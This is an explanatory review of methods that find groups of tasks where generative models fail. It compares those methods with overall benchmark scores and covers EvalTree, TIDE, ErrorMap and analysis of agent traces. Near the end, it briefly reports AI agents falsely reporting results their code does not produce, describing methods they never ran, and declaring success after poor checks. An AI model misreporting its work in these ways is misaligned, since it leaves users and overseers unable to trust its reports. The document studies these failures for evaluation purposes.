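# Automatic discovery of failure patterns in generative models, compared with overall benchmark scores

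## What an overall score hides, and what counts as a failure pattern

Automatic failure discovery uses software to find which kinds of task a generative model gets wrong and to describe each kind in plain language. A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or sequences of actions; the best known are large language models, which produce text. Developers usually measure a model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and report the share of tasks it solved. This share, called the overall or aggregate score, makes models easy to rank but gives developers little idea of what to fix and users little idea of when to be careful.

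People have long analyzed errors by hand, reading the wrong answers and looking for what they share. Benchmarks now produce more results than anyone could read. *MADE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 8.66 million evaluation records covering 33 model families and 26 languages. Since 2025, many research groups have tried to automate error analysis, mostly by having other language models do the reading.

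### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models take a benchmark of 1,000 questions, divided into ten groups of 100. One answers 70 questions correctly in every group, while the other answers 76 correctly in nine groups and 16 in the tenth. Both score 70% overall, since 9 × 76 + 16 = 700.

Someone whose work falls in the tenth group should avoid the uneven model, and everyone else should prefer it. The uneven model's 84 wrong answers in the tenth group are 28% of its errors, and its developers could lift the overall score to 76% by bringing that group up to the level of the others. The even model's developers have no single weak group to fix.

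A table of ten scores would show which group is weak if the benchmark labelled all ten groups, but often nobody has thought to label the weak one. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for sorting questions by the skill they test, gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 75.1% on calculating combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

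Newer models with similar overall scores can also differ widely on specific topics. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test that spans many academic subjects. GPT-5.4 scored 85.2% overall and Claude scored 86.2%. Claude led by 19.1 points on questions about anatomical structure, while GPT-5.4 led on contract law, with 88.9% to Claude's 77.8%.

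An overall score can hide differences between types of input as well as between school subjects. One task in *SyntaxBench* (2026) asks whether a string of letters is a palindrome, the same backwards as forwards. The small model Qwen3.5-2B scored just under 70% overall, but it was right on 96.5% of the strings that were not palindromes and only 43% of those that were. It leaned heavily towards answering "no", while the overall score makes it look as if it partly knew how to do the task.

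Comparing two versions of one model by overall score has the same problem. Liu and colleagues describe an update that changed overall accuracy by 0.36 percentage points, even though it corrected 67 wrong answers and made 65 correct ones wrong.

### Failure cases and failure patterns

A failure case is one task on which the model's output is judged wrong. The judgment comes from an answer checker, which can be a reference answer, a program that runs the model's code, or another model. A failure pattern is a group of failure cases that share a condition or a cause, together with a description of what they share. Papers also use the terms "failure mode", "weakness" and "error category", though the meanings vary somewhat between papers.

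A failure pattern can be described by the topic of the input, the error in the output, or the cause of the error. For example, the same twenty wrong answers might all come from word problems that mix units, all add miles to kilometres without converting, and all occur because the model overlooks units in a table heading. Each description needs different evidence. Counting right and wrong answers is enough to establish a topic. Identifying an error requires a person or a program to read the outputs. A cause is a claim about what would happen if something were different, so establishing it requires an experiment, such as moving the units out of the heading and checking whether the mistake goes away.

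Topics are easily confused with failure patterns, because one topic can hold many kinds of error. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from bad formatting, an arithmetic slip or a fault in the test itself, even when the reasoning is sound. A model that is good at logic can therefore still score low on "logic puzzles". *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines failure modes so that they must reflect how the model fails and not merely what the question is about. By that standard, many published "weaknesses" are only topics. Knowing the topic still helps someone decide whether to trust the model with a task, but it is less useful to someone who has to repair the model.

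The cause of an error is hardest to infer from the error itself when the model is an agent, which acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, give the example of an agent that failed to deliver a report. The computation may have been too hard, or the agent may have finished it but stopped before saving the file. These faults need different repairs, but the checker records the same missing report for both.

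### Coverage and error ratio

Any two wrong answers have something in common, so a description needs some test of whether it is worth having. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers. For a group of tasks that fit a description:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers on the benchmark

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

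Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. One description fits 60 questions, of which the model misses 30. Its coverage is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%, and its error ratio is 30 ÷ 30, or 1.0. A much vaguer description, such as "questions that need several steps", fits 500 questions, of which the model misses 140. Its coverage is 140 ÷ 200, or 70%, and its error ratio is 140 ÷ 360, or about 0.39.

| Group | Questions | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
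|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise description | 60 | 30 | 30 | 15% | 1.0 |
| Vague description | 500 | 140 | 360 | 70% | 0.39 |
| The whole benchmark | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 100% | 0.25 |

Coverage alone rewards vague descriptions, since "all questions" scores 100%, while error ratio alone rewards tiny groups, since a group of one wrongly answered question contains no right answers and so has an infinite ratio. Judging a description's usefulness takes both measures. A user who stops trusting the model on the vague group avoids 140 wrong answers but loses 360 right ones, whereas doing the same on the precise group avoids 30 wrong answers and loses 30 right ones.

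In the bottom row of the table, an error ratio of 0.39 means that the model misses 28% of the group, compared with 20% of the whole benchmark. This difference is too small to be much of a discovery.

How high an error rate must be to count as a failure pattern depends on the use. Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, which is one wrong answer in three, but note that in medicine one in four might already deserve a warning. They tested the threshold on MathCAMPS, a set of school mathematics problems labelled by the skill each one tests. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills met the threshold and together covered 37.6% of the model's errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one did, covering 11.2%. GPT-4o's remaining errors could still follow other patterns, because school skills are only one way to group the questions.

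### The common tools

Most discovery systems begin by turning text into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often many hundreds, that a trained network assigns to a text or an image so that items with similar content lie close together. "Find the area of the triangle" lies near "compute the triangle's surface" and far from a question about contract law. Which items count as similar depends on what is embedded. In their work on ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues found that embedding the question alone tends to group failures by topic. They therefore first have a language model describe how the wrong answer differs from the right one, and then embed the question and that description together.

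Clustering uses the embeddings to sort items into groups that lie close together. K-means, a standard method, starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its items and repeats until little changes. It assigns every item to a group, even those unlike any others. HDBSCAN, which ProbeLLM uses, looks for dense regions and leaves items outside them ungrouped. Neither method describes the groups it finds, so a language model then has to put into words what the items in each group have in common. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models pass and which fail them, rather than by similarity of text, so two tasks with no words in common can end up together.

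A model judge is a language model that grades, compares or labels outputs. Discovery systems use judges at nearly every step, including to mark answers, name the error in a wrong one, and decide whether a new question fits a description. In ErrorMap, the judge is given the question, any reference answer and correct answers from other models, and must identify the first major error in the failed output. This design is sensible, but model judges can still be badly wrong. In Saban's study of attacks on agents, the success rate according to a model judge differed from the rate in real execution by 73 to 100 percentage points. Partly because judges can be wrong, Huang and colleagues restrict ProbeLLM to questions with verifiable answers.

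Held-out data are tasks or failures that researchers set aside while they look for patterns, then use to test whether those patterns are due to chance. If a model has a 70% chance of answering any given question correctly, and 1,000 questions are split into fifty groups of 20, the worst group will more likely than not score 45% or lower by chance. A language model can easily write a convincing description of that group, but on 20 fresh questions of the same kind, the model being tested will probably score near 70%. Chen and colleagues split each benchmark sample of 3,000 questions in half, find the weak groups on one half and check them on the other. Held-out data do not protect against a biased judge, because the judge will make the same mistake on both halves.

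### Where the methods came from

The search for hidden weak groups began with classifiers, models that put an input into one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers called a group of examples with a shared attribute a "slice", and the search "slice discovery". *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. These models had learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and often went wrong on patients without one, for whom a missed collapsed lung could be fatal. No label in the data recorded whether a drain was present, so no table of scores would have shown the problem.

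Eyuboglu and colleagues require that the model do worse on a slice and that the slice be coherent, meaning that a person can see what its examples have in common. Their method, Domino, embeds images and text in a shared space, looks for clusters with many errors, and describes each cluster using the phrases nearest to it. In tests where the slices were known in advance, Domino recovered 36% of them, more than earlier methods did.

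d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, took a more direct route. They used the numbers in the last hidden layer of the model under test as the embedding, and searched for the region with the highest average error, on condition that the region held at least a set share of the data. On a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews, d'Eon and colleagues turned up a region of reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, consistently marked as negative. They also looked at the reviews with the largest individual errors. Those were almost all mislabelled, with star ratings that contradicted the text. A list of a model's worst failure cases can thus consist largely of mistakes in the benchmark.

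The practice of describing patterns in sentences owes much to a separate line of work. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five samples from each of two sets of text and asked how the sets differed. Five samples are far too few to trust, so they used a second model to check each proposed difference on 400 random pairs and select the best. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the user state a goal and reserved half of each set for checking. They define the validity of a description as the share of one set that fits it minus the share of the other that does.

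This method can find failure patterns if one set contains the questions a model failed and the other contains those it solved, and several later studies use it this way. The 2023 paper has an early example, which compares two language models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Where the models disagreed, the questions that one got right were more often informal or slangy than those the other got right, by 8 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues call their automatic validity scores "informative yet unreliable", as the scores had a rank correlation of 71% with human ratings. They also warn that the method finds correlations, not causes. Slang may cause a model's errors, or it may be common in texts that are hard for some other reason.

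### When to believe a description

A modern system for finding failure patterns will almost always return a list of fluent, plausible weaknesses, whether or not the model has them. Zeng and colleagues call such a list a weakness profile and set three requirements for it. The weaknesses should be real, so that the model scores low on new tasks that fit the descriptions. The list should be complete. Each entry should be specific enough to act on, but not so narrow that it covers only a handful of odd questions.

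These aims conflict. A longer list misses fewer weaknesses but includes more flukes, and narrower descriptions leave fewer tasks for checking each one. Completeness is the hardest to establish, because measuring it requires knowing all of a model's weaknesses beforehand, and nobody knows that for a real model. Confirming a weak group on fresh tasks is good evidence that the weakness exists, but a search that finds no weak groups may have missed some.

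## Sorting benchmark questions by the skill they test

The easiest place to look for failure patterns is in a model's existing benchmark results. The right and wrong answers are already recorded, so a researcher only has to sort the questions into sensible groups, score each group and report the low ones. But several thousand questions can be grouped in countless ways, and some groups will score low by chance. These methods therefore need a good way to sort the questions and a good test of whether a low score reflects a real weakness.

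EvalTree, the method of Zeng and colleagues, is worth following in detail, because later researchers have used it as the method to beat.

### How EvalTree builds its groups

EvalTree first gives each question and its correct solution to a language model, by default GPT-4o mini, which writes a short phrase naming the skill the question tests. The phrase must describe the skill specifically but leave out the question's details. For example, a problem about seating five guests might be labeled "counting arrangements of distinct objects".

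EvalTree then embeds the phrase rather than the question, because two questions can share most of their words and still need different skills. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) found in tests on questions about images that similarity between questions was a poor guide to whether they tested the same skill.

Next, EvalTree runs K-means on the embeddings of the whole benchmark. It tries every number of groups from two to ten and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. For a single question:

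silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is the question's average distance from the other questions in its group, and b is its average distance from the questions in the nearest other group. A question with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A question gets a negative score if it is closer to another group than to its own. The silhouette score of a division is the average of its questions' scores.

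EvalTree makes each group a branch of a tree and divides it again in the same way. It stops dividing a group when no division has a positive score, and each question in that group becomes a leaf. A language model then names the branches from the bottom up, summarizing the phrases under each one into a broader phrase. The root of the finished tree is the whole benchmark, and each node, or point where the tree divides, is a group of questions with a description and a score.

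Building the tree does not involve the model under test, so the same tree can be used for any number of models. The drawback is that the tree groups questions by the skills they require, not by how a model fails. If a model fails whenever a number exceeds a million, whatever the skill, its failures will be scattered across the tree and no node will stand out.

*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that sorting whole questions is too coarse, because a group of questions cannot show which part of an answer went wrong. It instead sorts grading criteria, such as "the response cites the controlling statute", so one question can appear in several branches of the tree. The tree holds 20,443 criteria for finance and legal questions. This method locates failures more precisely, but it works only for benchmarks where someone has written such criteria.

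### Deciding which groups to report

An EvalTree user picks an accuracy threshold, say 50%. At each node, EvalTree runs a binomial test, which calculates the probability that the model would get no more questions right than it did if its true accuracy on them were 50%. If that probability is below 5%, the node tests as weak.

A weak node does not go on the list yet, because its low score may come from only one of its branches. Zeng and colleagues give the example of algebra. Suppose the algebra node has 300 questions and the model gets 120 of them right, or 40%. One branch covers the four basic operations, where the model gets 90 out of 150 right (60%), and the other covers abstract algebra, where it gets 30 out of 150 right (20%). Reporting all of algebra as a weakness would be misleading, since the model does reasonably well on half of the questions.

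EvalTree therefore reports a node only if all its children with at least 20 questions test as weak too. Here the four operations do not test as weak, so EvalTree moves down the tree and evaluates abstract algebra separately. Once it reports a node, it skips the nodes below, so no question counts towards two weaknesses.

The rule can also miss real weaknesses. Suppose a model answers 36 of 100 questions correctly in a node, with 9 of 25 correct in each of the node's four children. If the model's true accuracy were 50%, the chance of scoring this low would be about 0.3% for the whole node but 11% for each child. No child tests as weak, so EvalTree does not report the parent, despite strong evidence that the model is weak there. EvalTree also accepts nodes with as few as five questions. At a true accuracy of 50%, a model has a 3% chance of getting all five wrong, which is low enough for EvalTree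 to list the node as a weakness.

### EvalTree against two simpler methods

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two methods that make flat lists. One of them, TextDiff, is their adaptation of Zhong and colleagues' method for describing how two sets of texts differ. GPT-4o reads 50 questions that the evaluated model failed and 50 that it solved, then proposes 20 weaknesses. Another model decides which benchmark questions test each proposed skill. The weakness profile consists of the skills on which the evaluated model's accuracy is lowest.

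QualEval, which Murahari and colleagues published in 2024, starts from skills instead of failures. A language model lists the skills needed for small batches of questions and merges the lists until 20 skills remain. It then rates each skill's relevance to each question from 1 to 5, and an optimization program assigns every question to two skills to maximize total relevance. The skills on which the tested model scores lowest become the profile.

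For the main comparison, Zeng and colleagues divided the MATH benchmark into 4,000 problems for finding weaknesses and 1,000 for checking them. GPT-4o mini selected the held-out problems that needed each described skill, and the researchers measured accuracy on those. This checks the description as well as the group, because a vague description also matches problems that the model can solve. Both models they tested had the lowest average accuracy on the weaknesses that EvalTree identified, and EvalTree also did best on WildChat, a collection of real user requests.

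Some of the individual weaknesses are less convincing than the averages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, solved 48.7% of the held-out problems overall, but it solved 60% of those on matrices and determinants, which TextDiff listed as a weakness. QualEval listed "logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", where the model solved 48.9%, slightly more than its overall score. EvalTree found a clear weakness in polynomial equations with complex roots, where the model solved 16.7%, but it also listed work with different numeral systems, where the model solved 46.5%, barely below its overall score.

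The comparison also overstates how well all three methods work, because Zeng and colleagues used the held-out problems both to choose the best list and to score it. For each minimum list length, they tried every threshold and plotted the lowest held-out accuracy. A method that produces more distinct lists gets more attempts at a low accuracy, which may have helped EvalTree, since its threshold can take any value and the other two methods only rank 20 candidates. TextDiff had a different advantage in using the same labelling step as the evaluation. EvalTree also did better at recovering planted weaknesses and at guiding the choice of training data.

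To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much in model use as EvalTree, and QualEval about 8 times as much. EvalTree needs one call to a language model per question and one per node, however many weaknesses it reports. TextDiff goes through all the questions again for every proposed weakness, and QualEval writes out a reason for each of its 20 ratings per question.

### A second comparison, on newer models

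Chen and colleagues reran all three methods on five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare them with their own method, TIDE. TIDE also builds a tree, but uses the models' scores to choose the splits. At each node, a language model proposes ten ways to split the questions, using only the questions and their reference answers. TIDE keeps the split that makes each model's results most uniform within the groups and the differences between models largest. Every group must have at least 100 questions.

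The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between a model's overall score and its held-out score on the weak groups, averaged over the five models. BBH is a collection of separate reasoning tasks, DROP tests reading comprehension with some arithmetic, and BBQ tests for social bias.

| Method | MMLU-Pro | BBH | DROP | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| QualEval | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
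| EvalTree | 6.5 | 14.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| TIDE | 5.2 | 24.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 |

Most of the "weaknesses" that TextDiff and QualEval found nearly disappeared on new questions. EvalTree did well on BBH, where the tasks differ clearly, and on MMLU-Pro, but found almost nothing on DROP and BBQ. Chen and colleagues had an interest in their own method winning. They used EvalTree's official code and default settings, but gave it only 1,500 questions per benchmark, fewer than Zeng and colleagues had.

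Chen and colleagues also measured whether the weak groups kept their order of severity from one half of the questions to the other, and EvalTree's groups mostly did not. On fresh MMLU-Pro questions from EvalTree's weak groups, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 12 points below its average, but the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Chen and colleagues take such results as a sign that EvalTree's groups fit only the questions used to find them. That seems too harsh, since a 12-point gap on fresh questions is a real weakness. The low correlation does show that developers should not rely on EvalTree to identify the worst weakness.

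TIDE's advantage comes from using the scores to choose splits. When Chen and colleagues picked at random from the same proposed splits, the average gap fell from 13.6 points to 1.5. A language model can suggest many reasonable ways to sort questions, but most of them have little to do with where models fail.

### When the fault lies in the benchmark

A model can score low on a group of questions for reasons unrelated to its ability. Zeng and colleagues found an example when they applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They ranked 64 models at each node using Elo ratings, computed from wins and losses as in chess, and looked for nodes where strong models ranked unexpectedly low.

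One such node was described as "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". The small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on this node. A reader who saw only the description might conclude that GPT-4 was bad at handling sensitive subjects.

Another possible explanation is that voters preferred models that complied with toxic requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the prompts at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% in the whole benchmark. The stronger models often refused these requests, while the weaker ones complied. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters at this node chose the toxic one 86.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% across the benchmark. The gap is wide, though the node's figure may rest on as few as 38 votes, since 33 out of 38 is 86.8%.

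EvalTree had found a real pattern in the votes, but the weakness was in the benchmark, which counted a refusal as a loss. Someone had to read the prompts to discover this, because the node's description would not have been enough.

### Low scores that come from chance

A score on a set of questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of this estimate, which is the typical size of its error, for answers that are either right or wrong:

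standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

Splitting a benchmark into small groups of questions produces scores that are less precise than the overall score. For a score of 70% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. On 30 questions, it is 8.4 points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 70% on 30 questions is compatible with a true accuracy from about 54% to 86%.

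Published comparisons sometimes ignore how few questions a category contains. In *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis*, Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose task categories and discard the vague ones. On a programming benchmark, they report that CodeLlama-70B beat GPT-4o at network operations, by 38.98% to 37.29%, despite a much lower overall score. Those percentages match 23 and 22 right answers out of 59, so the lead is probably a single task. Their finding that GPT-4o was much worse at network operations than at programming in general, where it scored 60.5%, is better supported.

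*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars from this formula are usually far too narrow for groups of fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model misses all ten questions in a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's accuracy is known exactly. EvalTree avoids this particular mistake because it uses a binomial test, which calculates the probabilities exactly.

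Both the formula and the binomial test assume that questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP has many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may miss several questions. Accounting for this tripled the standard error in Miller's calculation for DROP. Groups sorted by skill probably have the same problem, because questions about one passage often need similar skills and end up in the same group. Grading criteria are also affected. Gupta and colleagues require more than 30 criteria per weak group to keep scores stable, but several of those criteria may apply to the same answer.

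Testing more groups also produces more false weaknesses. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on every kind of question, so it has no special weaknesses. If a researcher tests whether accuracy is below 70% in each of 400 groups, with a 5% chance of a false positive each time, they will find about 20 weaknesses (5% of 400), all of them false. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

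Picking out the worst group exaggerates the effect. If the model's true accuracy is again 70% on each of 100 groups of 20 questions, the chance that it gets nine or fewer right in a given group (45% or less) is about 1.7%. The chance that at least one of the 100 groups scores that low is 1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The worst group will therefore typically appear to be at least 25 points below the model's average, even though the true accuracy is the same in every group.

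Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for multiple comparisons, and suggest accounting for them when choosing the threshold. The standard alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted chance of error by the number of tests (*Robust subgroup discovery*, 2021). For 400 tests, 5% becomes 0.0125%. The next table compares the two remedies for groups of 20 questions and a model whose usual accuracy is 70%.

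| Test applied to each group of 20 | Right answers that count as weak | False weaknesses expected in 400 normal groups | Chance of catching a group with true accuracy 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70%, no correction | 10 or fewer | 19 | 87% |
| Below 70%, Bonferroni correction | 5 or fewer | 0.02 | 13% |
| Below 50%, no correction | 5 or fewer | 0.02 | 13% |

Lowering the threshold to 50% happens to have exactly the same effect here as the Bonferroni correction. Zeng and colleagues' advice can therefore work, but EvalTree doesn't specify how low to set the threshold. Both remedies also miss seven out of eight groups with a severe weakness. Larger groups help far more than any choice of test. With 100 questions in each group, the Bonferroni correction would still detect nearly all groups with a true accuracy of 40%.

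The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a milder correction that limits the expected share of false entries on the list, rather than the chance of even one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply it to all comparisons between models across the parts of a benchmark, including any that a researcher might have preferred not to report.

### What fresh questions settle

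Testing the reported groups on held-out questions deals with the problem more directly. Luck in the search does not carry over to those questions, however many groups a researcher examined, so the groups' average score on them is a fair estimate. The gaps that Chen and colleagues measured on held-out questions are therefore better evidence than any test on the questions used for the search.

Testing many groups one at a time makes it more likely that at least one will score low by luck. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups of data on which a classifier performs poorly, therefore searches for groups in one part of the data, tests them on the other and corrects for the number tested. Sobhani and colleagues did the same with human votes between Llama 3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, finding five categories in 30% of the votes and testing them on the remaining 70% with a Bonferroni correction.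 The only category to pass was requests to make text more professional, where voters chose Llama's answer 35% of the time, compared with 52% across all requests. The paper's abstract presents Llama as weaker at humour and better at psychological insight, but neither difference passed the test.

If a test on fresh questions fails to confirm a difference, that is weak evidence that the difference isn't real. With only a few dozen fresh questions in a group, the standard error is 7 to 10 points, so the test can miss a sizeable weakness. In a fixed benchmark, using more questions to search for weaknesses leaves fewer for checking them.

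When a benchmark has too few questions, researchers can write more. Sobhani and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to write 370 new questions in four weak categories of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four Claude models scored between 10 and 38 points lower on these questions than they did overall. But the scores may have been lower because the new questions were harder than the originals or had more faulty answers. New questions in categories where the models do well would have helped to show whether the drop came from the categories or from the new questions themselves.

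Testing on a held-back part of the same benchmark has the opposite weakness, because both parts share the benchmark's faults. For example, voters on Chatbot Arena would have preferred toxic answers in any random half of the votes. Questions from a different benchmark are a stricter test. Chen and colleagues sorted MMLU-Pro questions with a tree built on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, and sorted MMLU questions with a tree built on MMLU-Pro. In both directions, all five models scored below average on the weak groups, by 1.6 to 11.7 points. The gap was often small, but flaws in a single benchmark could not easily have produced it.

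Even a weakness that appears on several benchmarks may not be specific to the model, because some kinds of question are hard for every model. A developer who wants to know where a rival model does better needs both models' scores. Sobhani and colleagues also warn that a low score on a group of questions does not show what causes it.

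## Reading wrong answers and agent traces for the cause

Several recent systems try to find out why a model scores low on some kind of question by having a language model read each failed output and identify the mistake. They analyze existing outputs without changing the task or the model, which keeps them simple but limits what they can establish about causes.

### How ErrorMap labels an error

ErrorMap, by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, has two stages. In the first, a model judge compares each wrong answer with the reference answer, if there is one, and with other models' correct answers. The other models' answers help because they usually include the working, while a reference is often just a number or a letter.

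The judge uses this material to list what a correct solution needs, such as a formula, a fact or a step in the argument. For each item, it records whether the wrong answer contains it and how well, with a quotation as evidence. It then picks out the first major error, summarizes it in a few sentences and gives it a short label.

Suppose a question asks for the price of tiling a room, including tax. The model calculates the floor area correctly, makes a mistake in converting square feet to square metres, and leaves out the tax. The judge should label this a unit conversion error. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose to label the first major error because an early mistake often makes later steps wrong. In this example, though, the conversion error didn't cause the model to leave out the tax, and ErrorMap doesn't count that second mistake.

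The second stage turns thousands of labels into a taxonomy, a set of categories arranged in layers. A language model reads the labels in batches of 500, along with how often each one occurs, and proposes at most 25 categories. It revises the categories as it reads more batches and reviews the whole list at the end. A language model then assigns every label to a category. ErrorMap can repeat the process inside each category to create subcategories, down to three layers by default.

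The sorting in this stage relies on the labels and does not recheck the answers, so if the judge misdiagnosed an answer in the first stage, nothing later corrects the mistake.

### What ErrorAtlas found

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to results from 83 models on 35 datasets, which covered general knowledge, medicine, tables, programming and tool use. They chose tasks where models write enough for a judge to analyse, since a bare "B" doesn't show what went wrong. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total. The resulting taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, has 17 main categories. The most common, in order, are logical reasoning errors, missing required elements and computation errors.

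A missing required element is something the question asked for that the answer leaves out, such as the second half of a two-part question or a constraint on the solution. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that researchers had hardly discussed this kind of error, except in work on document retrieval. They point out that it could be serious in medicine, where symptoms may usually suggest one diagnosis but a detail of the case suggests another. Omissions can occur on any topic, so sorting questions by skill would probably miss them.

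The measured rate of omissions depends partly on the method. A judge that starts with a checklist of what the answer needs can more easily notice what is missing, which may raise the count. Counting only the first major error may lower it, because omissions near the end of an answer are not counted if there is an earlier mistake.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also examined errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three difficult benchmarks used to test reasoning. By their count, about 44% of the errors were only weakly connected to reasoning and were more technical, such as computation errors, missing elements and counting errors. This supports their argument that poor reasoning is not always the cause of a low score on a reasoning benchmark. The exact figure is less convincing, because the ErrorAtlas definition of counting errors includes cases omitted "in combinatorial reasoning", which sounds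 like a failure of reasoning.

The categories can also show how two models differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 4.8% higher on average than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on a general benchmark. Pro stood out mostly for making fewer computation errors and leaving fewer arguments incomplete. A company that mainly wanted help with writing might therefore decide that Pro was not worth the extra cost.

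### How well the categories hold up

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked ErrorAtlas in three ways. They first measured what share of 7,049 errors fit any of its categories, and found that 95.2% did. This test is fairly easy to pass with categories as broad as "logical reasoning error".

They then tested whether ErrorMap had put errors in the right categories. They gave a second model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, errors with two labels each, ErrorMap's own and another picked at random from the taxonomy. It chose ErrorMap's label 92% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

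Most random alternatives are easy to reject. If a model makes an algebra mistake, "inappropriate refusal" is obviously wrong, but choosing between "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning" may be hard. Suppose 60% of the assigned labels are the best available and always win, while the other 40% are only roughly right and win four times out of five. The judge would still prefer the assigned label 92% of the time (60 + 0.8 × 40 = 92). The result therefore rules out careless sorting, but many of the labels could still not be the best available.

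For the third check, they rebuilt the taxonomy twice, once with a larger sample and different prompts, and once with a smaller sample and a smaller model. They compared the versions by hand and found no significant gaps, which suggests that the main categories do not depend on one particular judge.

Comparing ErrorMap's results with human classifications is more informative. The MMLU-Pro paper classified GPT-4o's errors by hand, attributing 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to other causes. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution, although two of its categories corresponded to a single human one. But the two methods could produce similar totals while assigning different causes to individual errors.

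### Agent traces and fixed lists of failure modes

An agent's trace may contain hundreds of actions, and the final output can hide what the agent did. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analyses 800 traces of agents doing research tasks and warns that an agent may report a result its own code does not produce, or describe a method it never ran. A judge cannot detect either problem from the report alone, so the study gives its judge all the files the agent created.

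One way to analyse traces is to check each one against a fixed list of failure modes. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, lists 14 failure modes that researchers drew from more than 1,600 traces. Some are problems with the system's design, such as losing the conversation history. Others are communication failures, such as not asking for clarification, or checking errors, such as wrongly concluding that the task is done.

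In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of agents investigating faults in running computer systems. The traces came from IT-Bench, a benchmark of IT work. The score is mean recall, roughly the share of the correct answers an agent found.

| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed trace | Traces with lost conversation history |
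|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that Gemini tends to fail because of one isolated problem, while the weaker models accumulate errors. An average of 2.6 failure modes is hard to reconcile with a single isolated problem, but the models clearly differ.

Their most useful step was to compare failed traces with successful ones. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs. Someone who read only the failed traces could have mistaken repetition for a major cause of failure. Repetition is often sensible in this kind of work, because an engineer may query the same measurement several times to see whether a service has recovered.

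Incorrect verification, in which an agent checks its work badly and declares success, was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it "fatal" and the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but later in the article they list it among the failures that agents can recover from.

The label may also be partly circular. When an agent makes a brief check and accepts its answer, a reader will probably call the check inadequate if they know the answer was wrong, but see no problem with the same check if they know the answer was right. "Incorrect verification" would then predict failure even if better checks did nothing to prevent it.

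Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may finish. The advice is reasonable, but the IT-Bench traces provide no test of it. They cite improvements of up to about 15.6% from manual changes such as better prompts and up to 53% from changes to the system's structure, but these figures come from earlier work on MAST.

### Looking for patterns across many traces

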